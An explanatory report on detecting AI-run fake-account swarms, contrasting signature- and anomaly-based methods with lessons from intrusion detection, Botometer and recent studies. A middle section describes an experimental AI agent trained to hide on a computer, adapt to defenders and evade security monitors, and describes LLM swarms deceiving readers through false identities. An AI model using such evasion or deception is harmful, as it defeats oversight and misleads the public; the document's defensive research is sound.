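# Anomaly-based and signature-based detection of coordinated fake accounts run by AI agents

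## Fake account networks, AI agents and two ways to detect them

Social media platforms have two main ways of finding fake accounts. Signature-based detection looks for known traits of fake accounts, while anomaly-based detection looks for departures from normal behaviour. Both terms come from computer security, where they describe ways to spot network intruders. The bots that platforms first learned to catch were crude and often copied one another's posts. Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write a different post for every account and decide when and where to publish it.

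Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a for-hire network with 1,044 Instagram accounts, in which clusters of automated accounts used AI to mass-produce comments that fitted the posts they answered. A firm could run a similar network of a thousand accounts for a mayoral candidate, giving each account a name, a photograph and a history of posts about other things. When the local paper writes about a housing scheme, forty of the accounts might comment over the course of the day, one complaining about parking and another remembering the market that used to stand there. No two comments would share a sentence, and a moderator who opened any single account would find nothing wrong with it. Whether anomaly-based or signature-based detection can find such accounts, and whether it helps to examine all thousand together, depends first on what the platform is looking for.

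### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour and swarms

Facebook, now part of Meta, introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018, after Russia's Internet Research Agency had used the platform to influence the 2016 US election. The first definition covered groups of pages or people who work together to "mislead others on who they are or what they are doing". A 2019 revision made fake accounts central to the definition. Meta's current *Inauthentic Behavior* policy limits the term to sophisticated operations in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has removed an earlier requirement that the operators mainly seek to manipulate public debate, so a network working for a purely commercial client can now qualify.

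The definition does not depend on what the accounts post. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) explains that most of what manipulation campaigns share is not provably false, and would be acceptable political speech if it came from authentic accounts. The complaint about parking may well be true, but the accounts deceive readers by making it look as if forty neighbours wrote in.

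A definition based on false identity leaves out many coordinated campaigns. In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve places at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then cancelled, leaving the organisers with inflated expectations and many empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 125 papers, cites the case to show how much a platform's judgement of a campaign depends on the definition it uses. Google and Twitter both classed the Chinese propaganda campaign known as Spamouflage as an influence or information operation, while Reddit judged its posts one-sided and low-quality but not in breach of its rules. The survey also distinguishes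 authenticity from harm. Some hate groups consist of genuine users who coordinate openly and do harm, while Arab Spring protesters hid their identities from their governments but meant no harm.

Older networks of this kind won attention through repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a successor. An AI agent account is one whose posts and actions an LLM chooses with little human direction, and a malicious swarm, in their definition, is a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties:

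- they keep persistent identities and memory;
- they coordinate towards shared objectives while they vary tone and content;
- they adapt in real time to engagement, to cues from the platform and to human responses;
- they operate with minimal human oversight;
- they can deploy across platforms.

The second property causes the most difficulty for detection, because investigators usually expose a network by showing that its accounts behave suspiciously alike. It is unclear how many swarms fully meet this definition, as Schroeder and colleagues describe partly documented trends and partly projections. In August 2026 Meta reported that it had not yet seen threat actors deploy agentic AI, meaning systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, extensively at scale. It described the automated clusters in the for-hire network as "lower-sophistication", which makes them more like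 an old botnet with better-written posts than a swarm.

### A test for telling signatures from anomalies

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology described both methods for computer networks in its *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007). Signature-based detection looks for patterns that correspond to known threats. Anomaly-based detection compares activity with a model of normal activity, which the guide calls a profile but is more commonly called a baseline, and reports significant deviations. One of the guide's examples, a baseline of how many e-mails a user normally sends, applies directly to social media.

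For accounts, a signature is a trait or pattern taken from known fake accounts and used to recognise more of them. An anomaly is a departure from the baseline, flagged without reference to any known fake. The distinction is less clear in real detectors, but most can be classified by whether their builders fitted them to known fake accounts or to normal ones. If the builders could have made a detector without anyone ever having caught a fake account, it detects anomalies.

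A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort accounts into bots and humans. *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (Cresci, 2020) describes one called Botometer, which weighs more than 1,200 features of an account, including its profile, its network of contacts and the timing of its actions. Botometer learns from both human and bot accounts, which *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes as the usual practice. It learns what separates the two groups rather than modelling normal behaviour alone, so it needs examples of known bots. This makes it a signature detector, even though nobody wrote its pattern down and perhaps nobody could. Like other signature detectors, it works best on accounts that resemble the bots it already knows.

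A limit on posting rates can be an anomaly rule or a signature, depending on why it was chosen. If a platform measures how often ordinary users post, finds that almost none exceed 150 posts a day, and flags whoever does, it is using anomaly detection. If an engineer sets the same limit because last month's botnet posted 160 times a day, the rule is a signature. Both rules would flag the same accounts today. When ordinary users start to post more, the owner of the anomaly rule has a reason to raise the limit, but the signature stays tied to a botnet that may no longer exist. Neither rule would do much against the mayor's thousand accounts. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) counts posting rates and follower counts among the simple signs that have become unreliable now that bots can use LLMs to mimic human behaviour.

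Some detectors start out anomaly-based and become signature-based. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan, that an operator had apparently stockpiled for later use in scams. The accounts lay dormant and produced almost no behaviour to analyse, but their names and other signals made them detectable from the moment of registration. A script seemed to have generated the names in Hindi without regard for the language, and some consisted of repeated single consonants that no one could pronounce. Meta compared them to a person being called "SSSSS KKKKK". Such a name is at first an anomaly against a baseline of real names, because a Hindi speaker would find it odd without knowing anything about fake accounts. Once an engineer writes the pattern into a rule that blocks similar accounts, the rule is a signature. Investigators often combine the two methods this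 way. An anomaly leads them to something new, and they turn what they find into a signature, which takes little effort to apply and works until the operator changes the script.

The test cannot settle one last hard case, in which a woman who writes English with difficulty asks an AI assistant to draft her comments on local politics and posts them under her own name. A baseline from before such assistants existed might flag her prose as unusual, and a classifier trained on AI-written bot posts might flag it too. Both would be right about the text, but neither would have shown inauthentic activity, because she is who she says she is. Schroeder and colleagues place such uses in a grey area and think that, with clear disclosure and no impersonation, they could help people who lack time or language skills take part in civic life. A version of the problem existed before LLMs. Cresci describes "cyborgs",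 accounts run partly by a person and partly by software, which neither "bot" nor "human" describes accurately. Meta's definition depends on whether someone has used a false identity to deceive, and an unusual writing style is poor evidence of that.

### One account or the whole group

Account-level detectors classify each account separately, while group-level detectors check whether several accounts behave too alike to be independent. According to Cresci, the first work aimed specifically at automated accounts on social networks appeared in January 2010, and the vast majority of early attempts examined accounts individually. From about 2012, several teams turned to groups instead. Bots had come to look more like human users than like older bots, but a single operator still controlled many of them at once, which left traces across the group.

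Both signature and anomaly detection can be applied to single accounts or to groups. Botometer applies a signature to single accounts, and the posting limit drawn from ordinary users finds anomalies in single accounts. A program can find anomalies in a group by looking for accounts that share the same links far more often than strangers would. Signatures can also be used against groups. Meta, for example, builds defences specific to Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign it first reported in 2022, to stop its operators from coming back.

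The baseline for a group-level anomaly detector is harder to establish. It has to describe how alike unconnected people would look by chance, and Mannocci and colleagues find that the field still has no well-defined model of this. Real people, such as fans, activists or viewers of the same match, often act alike or at the same moment, and this organic coordination can be very tight. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) followed 195 public Telegram channels through the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. When one channel forwarded another's post, one in ten forwards came within roughly two minutes. A detector that treated a two-minute gap as proof of collusion would flag a lot of ordinary news-sharing, although some of those channels may have been colluding.

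For this reason Mannocci and colleagues split the work into two tasks. Detection means finding groups of users who act in concert, based on what they do. Characterisation means working out who the members are and what they want, including whether they are authentic. A common tool for the second task is a bot score for each member, which is account-level detection again. This is a serious weakness against the mayor's network. Even if the platform notices that forty accounts keep appearing under the same articles, bot scores will not distinguish them from a residents' association as long as each account passes for human. Cresci writes that group methods go wrong with small, loosely coordinated sets of bots, which give a detector too little evidence, and with highly coordinated humans, who look automated.

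### How to count the errors

Claims about detectors usually come down to three numbers. Suppose that 10,000 accounts comment on the mayoral race and that the candidate's thousand are among them. The base rate, the share of all the accounts examined that are fake, is then 10%. A detector goes through them all with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
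| Genuine accounts | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 890 | 9,110 | 10,000 |

The detection rate is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that it wrongly flags, here 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake, here 800 of 890, or about 90%. The false positive rate is easily mistaken for the share of flagged accounts that are genuine, which is about 10% in this example. Unlike the other two measures, precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that are fake.

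A stricter threshold for flagging accounts wrongly flags fewer real people but misses more fakes. According to the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, no one can eliminate both kinds of error in intrusion detectors, and in most cases reducing one increases the other.

The 200 is the hardest figure in the table to obtain outside an experiment, because counting the fakes a detector missed requires another way of knowing which accounts are fake. Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that researchers almost never have this information for a real platform. Researchers instead use lists of accounts that platforms have suspended or taken down, which are incomplete and lean towards the kinds of fakes platforms already know how to catch. A detector can score well on these lists and still miss every network of a new type. Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by writing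 their own campaigns and inserting them into data from real channels, so they knew every member.

### Who can see what

Detection is difficult partly because different parties hold different evidence, and platforms have the most. Besides the posts, they hold technical indicators, which are traces outside the content such as a shared device, a network address or a pattern of registrations. Earlier in 2026, Meta removed a network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts appeared to be spread across many countries, but a small number of devices connected to a disproportionately large number of them, which the posts alone would not have revealed. Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

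Outside researchers have only public data to work from. The Telegram collection of Antonakaki and Ioannidis holds 1.07 million messages with their times, view counts and forwarding links. These are very useful for studying coordination, but such public data doesn't include logins or devices. Telegram also publishes no record of takedowns that researchers could use to check their suspicions. To show that a set of accounts belongs together, they have to rely on what the accounts say, when they say it and whom they amplify, all of which an LLM can easily vary.

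Companies that run AI models see a third part of the evidence, the prompts. Meta, which has its own chatbot, uses a classifier to flag prompts that ask for help with hacking, and it has published a breakdown of about a month of them. A company in the same position could notice, before any comments are posted, that a customer is asking for comments on a housing scheme in forty different voices, but it often would not know which accounts posted them. Meta also notes that threat actors typically use several models and platforms, so one provider may see only a fraction of the prompts. If the operator runs a model on their own machines, no company sees the prompts sent to it.

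In the mayor's case, the platform might find a thousand logins from a few dozen devices, the researcher would have forty dissimilar comments, and the AI company would have one customer with unusually heavy use. Meta concludes from its work on scams that no single defender has enough information to act as effectively alone as with partners. It found one network of more than 2,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts only after the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, an outside partner, shared e-mail addresses linked to fraud. Most of the accounts' activity on Meta's platforms was preparation for fraud that was to happen elsewhere.

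## What intrusion detection learned about anomalies and adaptive attackers

Computer security researchers had been working on anomaly detection for more than twenty years when researchers began to look for automated accounts on social networks in 2010. Dorothy Denning, then at SRI International, proposed the approach in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Intrusion detection researchers were the first to face several of the problems that platforms now have with AI agent accounts, including adversaries who study normal behaviour and copy it.

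### How a detector learns what is normal

Denning's model builds a profile of each user from the computer's log of who did what, and updates the profile as the user's habits change. A separate set of rules covers known kinds of misuse, so the model allowed for signatures from the start.

One of Denning's methods scores a deviation by its distance from the average. Suppose a payroll clerk opens 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 10. A day with 90 files is five standard deviations above the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of all observations can lie d or more standard deviations from the average, whatever the shape of the data. Days this unusual therefore make up at most 1 in 25 of the clerk's days, and usually far fewer. The system's operator chooses the value of d that sets off an alarm. The alarm is right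 if someone has stolen the clerk's password and is copying the payroll, but it may also go off at the end of the tax year, when the clerk has more files to open.

People are hard to profile this way because they change jobs, install software and pick up new habits. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs instead. They took the idea from the immune system, which can recognise almost any foreign particle without having met it before. They chose programs that run with full control over a Unix computer, because these are the most dangerous for an attacker to hijack and behave much the same from day to day. To open a file or use more memory, such a program has to send the operating system a request, known as a system call.

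The detector learns which calls normally follow which. In the paper's worked example, a program makes eight calls in a row: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. Looking up to three places ahead of each call, the detector records this database of normal behaviour:

| Call | Next call | Two calls later | Three calls later |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | read, getrlimit | mmap | mmap, close |
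| read | mmap | mmap | open |
| mmap | mmap, open, close | open, getrlimit | getrlimit, mmap |
| getrlimit | mmap | close | – |

Suppose the program runs again and its fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". Four pairs of calls in the new run are missing from the database. For example, "open" directly follows "open", which never happened before. A run of L calls, checked k places ahead, contains k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs. With L = 8 and k = 3, that is 3 × (8 − 2) = 18. The score is the share of pairs that do not match, 4 out of 18, or 22%.

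Forrest and colleagues tested the method mainly on sendmail, a program that delivers e-mail. They sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as much normal variation as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the database had only about 1,500 entries, and in a run of 10,000 calls almost no new entries appeared after the first 3,000. Other programs, such as a web server, scored between about 5% and 32% against sendmail's database. Three successful attacks on sendmail scored between 0.3% and 4.2%, and one on a printing program scored 1.4% against that program's own database.

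The team set no alarm threshold, so the experiment gives no detection rate or false positive rate. One result suggests that a good threshold would have been hard to find. When two mailboxes were mistakenly set to forward their mail to each other, so that messages bounced back and forth, the run scored 1.8%, six times as much as the weakest attack. A threshold low enough to catch that attack would also have flagged this innocent mistake. The artificial messages also limited the experiment, because any normal use they didn't cover would look like an attack. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji later collected normal behaviour from live use as well, in *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*.

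### What the method takes for granted

The experiment shows why anomaly detection appeals to security researchers. All four intrusions disturbed the normal pattern, even though the detector had been given no examples of attacks.

Anomaly detection assumes that attacks are rare and look different from normal use. Attacks need to be rare because a profile learned from live activity includes whatever happens often. If an intruder is already active while the detector is learning, the intrusion becomes part of the baseline.

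A detector can separate misuse from normal use only if the two differ, and better engineering cannot remove this mathematical limit. Helman and Liepins (1993), in *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse*, treated normal use and misuse as two random processes and proved that the difference between them bounds the accuracy of any detector. Suppose that 70% of the staff's commands concern e-mail and 30% concern files, while an intruder divides commands equally between the two. A detector that judges one command at a time can do no better than flag every file command, which catches 50% of the intruder's commands and 30% of the staff's. That gap of 20 percentage points equals the difference between the two mixes, and no rule that judges single commands can widen it. If the intruder's commands were also split 70% and 30%, the gap would be zero. Judging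 longer stretches of activity can help because small differences add up, but only if the intruder's activity differs from the staff's.

Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss attacks in which the hijacked program makes only its normal calls. They also expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with another user's password, since the programs then do nothing unusual. They suggested that user profiles might cover this second case, which is more like a fake account on a social platform.

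Carrie Gates and Carol Taylor questioned the assumptions more broadly in *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (2006). Denning had written about a single computer, and researchers had applied the same assumptions almost unchanged to whole networks. Automated probes constantly reach a network that is open to the internet, so hostile traffic may not be rare there. Unusual activity is not necessarily hostile either. Lecture slides from Stanford University, which cite Gates and Taylor, give the example of an account that fails to log in 10,000 times. Someone may be guessing passwords, or the owner may have changed the password and forgotten to update a script.

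### Why few anomaly detectors went into service

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined why network operators seldom used machine learning to find intruders, despite extensive research on anomaly detection. Machine learning was already working well for product recommendations and spam filtering. According to the Stanford University slides, which draw on their paper and use malware figures from 2011 and 2012, almost all network intrusion detectors in operation were signature-based.

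Part of the explanation is what machine learning does well. A book recommendation system looks for similarity and has millions of past purchases to learn from. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and only has to find enough differences to tell them apart. An anomaly detector has examples of almost nothing but normal activity, so it would need a perfect model of normal behaviour to decide whether something new falls outside it. The slides conclude that machine learning is better suited to finding variants of known attacks than to finding new ones, which contradicts the usual argument for anomaly detection.

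Mistakes also do more harm in security than in product recommendation, where a shopper who sees a poor suggestion just keeps shopping. A missed intruder can do severe damage, and a false alarm can take a trained analyst hours to rule out. Stefan Axelsson calculated in 1999 that because attacks make up a tiny part of all activity, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false.

Even a correct alarm may be of little use if it only reports that something is unusual. Sommer and Paxson described a "semantic gap" between such a report and a decision. An operator who learns that a computer's web traffic did not match its profile must still work out whether the cause is an attack, a fault or a new employee, and whether the traffic breaks any local policy. Spam filters don't have this problem, because the label "spam" needs little interpretation.

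Network traffic also varies far more than outsiders might expect. The volume of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications all change from hour to hour, with large bursts in between. An operator can make the baseline steadier by averaging over longer periods, but short attacks then disappear into the average. Baselines also transfer poorly between networks. In *IDSMorph*, Fu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained 16 existing detectors on one collection of traffic at a time and tested them on others. The detectors' F1 scores fell by an average of 55 points out of 100. The F1 score combines precision and detection rate and is high only when both are high. The detector in the mayoral example, with a precision of 90% and a detection rate of 80%, would score about 85.

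The last difficulty is testing whether a detector works. Real network traffic contains private communications, so organisations rarely share it. Removing the private parts can also remove features the detector needs, and simulated traffic may lack the irregularities of real traffic. Researchers who study fake accounts have a similar problem because they lack complete records of which accounts were genuine.

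Sommer and Paxson thought anomaly detection could still work, and advised researchers to look for a narrow class of attack and to understand why a feature should reveal it. The Stanford University slides illustrate this with two detectors. One looks for unusual frequencies of bytes in network traffic, on the assumption, questioned in the slides, that attacks will alter them. The other checks the length of what visitors enter into web forms, because one common type of attack has to send an unusually long entry.

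Signatures still handle much of routine detection. In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) used four security products to guard the same computer in July 2026. Suricata ran with 52,151 rules, Falco with 25 and Wazuh with its full default set, while Microsoft Defender also monitored behaviour. One researcher's choice of products is weak evidence about the industry, but Luo's own defence shows how signatures and anomaly detection can be combined. Its anomaly detector looks for programs that act at suspiciously regular intervals. Before it shuts one down, a rule checks whether the program was started from a hidden, deleted or temporary location. Luo added this check after the first round of tests because some harmless system programs also act at regular intervals.

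### Tests against adversaries that imitate

In 2002, researchers showed that an attacker could evade a detector like Forrest's by imitating a program's normal behaviour. Defenders have since tried to build detectors that make imitation harder, and two tests from 2026 give some idea of their progress.

Luo built both an attacker and a detector. The attacker is a small AI agent trained to stay hidden on a computer while it carries out tasks such as copying files, and it adapts when it senses that a defender is looking for it. It completed its tasks, and none of the four products detected it. The detector contains a small language model that learns which combinations of program, user, destination and timing normally occur together. Its other parts examine the rhythm of a program's actions, match known attack patterns and look for signs of adaptation.

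After three rounds in which each side responded to the other, the detector flagged 93% of the adversary's recorded events. The 7% it missed came from periods when the adversary was idle. Luo reports a false positive rate of 3.84% on machines the detector had not seen before, once it had adjusted to each of them. But in a separate test of what each part of the detector contributed, the full version had a false positive rate of 24.7% with the same 93% detection rate. It is therefore uncertain whether a defender could detect 93% of events while keeping the false positive rate at 3.84%.

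The results for the separate parts explain what gave the adversary away:

| Version of Luo's detector | Share of adversary's events flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All parts | 93.0% | 24.7% |
| Without known attack patterns | 90.1% | 11.7% |
| Rhythm of actions only | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Single events only | 0.4% | 2.4% |

The adversary's individual events looked more normal than those in the normal activity, but the rhythm of its actions over time exposed it. Adding known attack patterns raised detection by about three points and more than doubled the false alarms, because some of the patterns were weak and also matched innocent activity.

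Normal timing was much easier for the adversary to imitate than the normal mix of programs. Luo measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Training in mimicry cut the divergence for timing from 1.05 to 0.54, while the divergence for programs was 7.3. The adversary ran 37 different programs, against 88 in normal activity, and would have had to use many tools it did not need to close that gap. Luo argues more generally that an attacker can evade a rule with one change but has to resemble normal behaviour in many respects at once to evade a baseline.

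The advantage did not last through every round. In a later series, Luo let small variations of the adversary compete and kept those that did best. One variant survived all three of its ten-minute runs and finished its tasks without any patrol detecting it. A longer test might have ended differently, because a sweep near the end of each run deleted some of the variant's files, though it left the variant running. Still, the 93% measures the detector against one generation of the adversary.

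Luo also tested the detector on attacks by other people, using a public dataset from a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. The dataset records 500 Windows computers during ordinary use and then during three campaigns by a red team, people who attack a system to test it. Luo trained the detector on normal activity from about a week before the attacks. It flagged about 82% of the events in the first campaign and between 65% and 87% in the second. In the third, where the red team behaved most like ordinary users, it flagged 42% on one computer and 23% on another. It raised no false alarms on normal activity from the training period, but wrongly flagged between 5% and 24% of events on unaffected computers during the attacks. Luo attributes these false alarms to drift, the gradual change in what is normal. Drift cannot be the whole explanation, because the false alarm rate was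 highest on the first of the three days and lowest on the last.

Weak evidence can still add up. In one of Luo's experiments, about 9% of the adversary's events looked odd to the detector, compared with 2.7% of normal events. No analyst could act on a single odd event at those rates. The number of events needed for a confident verdict is roughly

N = (z₁ + z₂)² × q(1 − q) / Δ²

where q is the normal share of odd events, Δ is the difference between the two shares, and z₁ and z₂ depend on how rarely the defender is willing to raise a false alarm or miss an attack. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm and a 90% chance of detection, Luo's figures give about 240 events. If the adversary halves the difference, the defender needs four times as many.

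To handle varied traffic, Fu and colleagues built a detector, IDSMorph, that learns a separate baseline for each online service, since people who use the same service produce similar traffic even when they ask for different things. It treats the largest group of similar connections as normal and keeps updating that baseline. It also examines which clients use which services, so it can detect a connection that looks ordinary by itself but is unusual in that context.

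Fu and colleagues tested IDSMorph on three sets of attacks that concealed the contents of their traffic, posed as background noise, or matched the statistics of normal connections. IDSMorph's F1 score fell by less than 2 points, while the rival detectors' scores fell by more than 66. The team credits this partly to the comparison of clients and services, which an attacker does not defeat by making each connection look normal. The result is encouraging for detecting fake accounts as a group, although the team designed both the detector and the attacks.

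In a month-long trial of IDSMorph on a research organisation's network, red-team operators chose the attacks and their timing without telling the defenders in advance. IDSMorph detected every recorded attack with a precision of 99.99%. Hostile traffic made up less than 0.0005% of 2.27 billion records. If that share refers to records, the detector raised about one false alarm all month, which would be extraordinary for a working network. Outsiders cannot check the result because privacy and legal restrictions prevent the team from sharing the traffic. The operators mostly used familiar kinds of attack, such as password guessing, scanning and flooding servers with requests, so the trial is better evidence that IDSMorph can detect unannounced attacks than that it can detect attacks that imitate normal traffic.

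IDSMorph also needs most behaviour to be normal. If attackers supply most of the traffic to a service, their behaviour becomes the baseline. Fu and colleagues list coordinated imitation across several services as an unsolved problem, which is the closest their work comes to discussing a swarm.

### Intruders and influence accounts

An intruder must at some point do something forbidden, such as read the payroll or take over an administrator's account. Luo's adversary could imitate ordinary activity well enough to match none of the detector's known attack patterns, but it matched some when it tried to install itself permanently, because that required changes to particular parts of the system that the patterns covered.

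An influence account may never reach such a point. One of the mayoral candidate's accounts signs up, posts about football for a few months and then complains about parking, all of which the platform allows. The false identity and the hidden link to 999 other accounts break the rules, but neither is visible in the complaint. The platform does forbid registering such an account, but a successful false registration looks much like a genuine one. Sommer and Paxson's advice to find a feature that the attack has to disturb is therefore hard to follow when a detector examines one account at a time.

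Normal behaviour is also much broader on a social platform than inside a mail program. Forrest and colleagues estimated that sendmail's database of normal behaviour covered about 0.00005% of the possible patterns of system calls, which left plenty of room for an attack to stand out. They pointed out that if every possible pattern were normal, no anomaly could be found. The users of a large platform include people who post through the night, people who post once a year and people who write about a single topic. If the baseline is broad enough to include all of them, many fake accounts will also fall within it.

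Luo's finding about tools may only partly apply to fake accounts. A fake account could plausibly match a real user's posting rate more easily than the full range of that user's interests. But an intruder who runs extra programs is more likely to be discovered, while an operator can have a language model write about football with almost no effort. Operators can also experiment with less risk. An intruder who tests a defence risks losing access to the whole network, but someone with a thousand accounts can lose twenty and learn what got them banned.

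The majority condition can fail in small communities. The candidate's thousand accounts are a tenth of those that comment on the race, but if forty of them comment on an article that draws sixty comments in total, they outnumber the residents. A detector that used the largest group under that article as its baseline would treat the candidate's accounts as normal and the residents as anomalies.

Luo's calculation of 240 events gives one reason to analyze accounts together. If comments were as informative as the events in that experiment, an account that posted six comments during the campaign would give a detector far too little evidence. Forty such accounts would supply 240 comments, but the platform could combine them only if it already had grounds to treat the accounts as a group.

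## Signatures: recognising accounts that resemble known bots

A platform that has caught one fake account can look for others that resemble it. These may repeat an exact trace, such as a sentence, a photograph or a link. They may share a technical indicator, such as a device or a network address. Or they may fit a broader pattern that a classifier has learned from examples. An investigator can record a trace or an indicator in minutes, whereas a classifier needs thousands of accounts already labelled as bots or people.

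### Exact traces and technical indicators

An investigator can make a signature from an exact trace by copying something distinctive from a known fake account, and the platform then searches for other accounts that post it. Meta describes a network from Ukraine and Bulgaria where one cluster of accounts posted identical material in very quick succession. The operators also used LLMs to write unique articles for their websites, so they could presumably have varied the posts too.

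A text signature can still match a post after small changes in wording. A program can count the one-character edits needed to turn one post into another, called the edit distance. "Where will we park?" is two edits away from "Where will I park?", so a rule that allows a few edits would match them. The mayoral candidate's forty comments share no sentences, so no rule of this kind would link them.

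Links are harder to vary, because a campaign promoting a website has to direct people to it. Meta removed a small network tied to the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm it associates with Doppelganger. The network's ads led to websites posing as local news outlets. The ads sent readers through complex redirects, as Doppelganger's ads had in 2023 and 2024.

Platforms also match accounts by technical indicators. They list the devices, network addresses and phone numbers that a known account's operator used, then look for other accounts that used them. A match does not prove that two accounts have the same operator, since unrelated people share library computers and office networks. Operators also try to avoid matches. One Iranian network used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real network address, and another kept separate operators and devices for each of its brands. Meta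 found both networks but does not explain how. It says only that behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis exposed the networks in its report.

### Botometer, a signature learned from examples

Researchers at Indiana University released Botometer in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. *BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a way to measure how closely a Twitter account matches the known characteristics of social bots. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) calls it the most widely used bot-detection service. Between September 2020 and June 2023, it handled about 250 million queries on 99 million accounts. Most of the queries came from researchers and developers who checked long lists of accounts automatically.

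Botometer's features fall into six groups, and *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) gives examples of each. Its examples for four of the groups include the number of followers, the number of words in a tweet, the number of negative emotions and the time between consecutive tweets. The other two groups describe the account's friends and the network around it. Version 4, the last to score accounts live, used an account's 200 most recent tweets and recent tweets that mentioned it.

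*Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023), a chapter by Botometer's developers, lists 16 collections of labelled accounts used for different versions of Botometer. For some, researchers looked at each account and judged whether a person ran it. Others consisted of fake followers that researchers had bought, or of bots that their owners had declared. One early collection came from honeypots, decoy accounts that real users have little reason to contact, so researchers can assume that whoever does is malicious. According to *An Analysis of Socialbots Activity and Influence in Modern Japanese Social Media* (2023), version 1 was trained on about 15,000 bots and 16,000 people, and version 4 on about 64,000 bots and 51,000 people.

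The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes/no tests to an account, such as whether it has more than a certain number of followers, and then classifies it as a bot or a human. In the early versions, the score was the share of trees that classified the account as a bot. A score of 0.8 meant that 80% of the trees had done so, but users commonly read it as an 80% probability that the account was a bot.

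Version 3 added an actual probability, which takes into account that most accounts are not bots. It uses Bayes' theorem:

P(bot | S) = P(bot) × P(S | bot) / P(S)

Here S is the account's score, and P(bot) is the chance that a randomly chosen account is a bot, which the developers set at 15%. Suppose bots receive a certain score four times as often as people do. The probability that an account with that score is a bot is then (0.15 × 4) / (0.15 × 4 + 0.85 × 1), or about 41%. The account is more likely to belong to a person, even though its score is more common among bots.

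Version 4 replaced the single forest with several specialised ones. The developers had noticed that people behave fairly alike, while different types of bot have different identifying features. For example, fake followers follow many more accounts than follow them back, whereas the emotional tone of tweets is more useful for recognising political spambots. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (2020) lists six bot classifiers, for fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, astroturf (fake grassroots campaigns), financial bots and others. Another classifier specialises in human accounts, and a low score from it indicates a person.

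Botometer uses the result of its most confident classifier. If the spammer classifier gives an account 0.7, the highest score from the six bot classifiers, and the human classifier gives it 0.1, Botometer compares 0.7 with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The human classifier is more confident, so the account receives a low bot score. Yang and colleagues report that this design works better on unfamiliar accounts than a single random forest trained on all the data.

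Users who wanted to label an account as a bot or not still had to choose a threshold. Published studies have used thresholds from 2.5 to 4 on Botometer's later scale of 0 to 5, and Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, dispute the resulting bot counts. Botometer's developers advise against a single arbitrary threshold and recommend comparing the scores of groups of accounts.

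### How learned signatures aged

A classifier of this kind can recognise new bots only if they resemble old ones. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017), in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, tested this on three groups of newer spambots. The first group, which resembled the mayoral candidate's network in this report's example, consisted of almost 1,000 automated accounts run by a marketing firm for the runner-up in a mayoral election in Rome. The accounts had stolen photographs, invented biographies and thousands of followers each. They posted a few times a day, mostly quotations, songs and videos, and all of them retweeted each of the candidate's tweets within minutes. The second group promoted a mobile app, and the third advertised products on Amazon.

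Cresci and colleagues first checked whether Twitter had removed the accounts. After several years, at least 95% of each group were still active, about the same share as among genuine accounts. Twitter had suspended 99% of one group of older, cruder spambots and 73% of a set of purchased fake followers, but only 9% of another old group.

People did little better. The team paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts and took the majority verdict of at least three people for each account. They recognised 91% of the older spambots and 92% of the genuine accounts, but only 24% of the newer spambots.

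BotOrNot detected 21% of the Rome accounts and 95% of the Amazon accounts. A second classifier, which Cresci and colleagues rebuilt from earlier research, detected 17% and 41%. Their own method, which looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar sequences of actions, detected 97% and 86%. They had identified the spambots by comparing accounts with one another, which may have favoured methods that do the same.

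Botometer soon improved at detecting these bots. In *LOBO* (Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2018), between 92% and 99% of accounts from the same three groups scored above 0.5. Botometer's developers had added the 2017 collection to the training data for version 3, which may explain the improvement. In the same test, fewer than 3% of the "Bursty Bots", a botnet that lured people to blacklisted websites, scored above 0.5.

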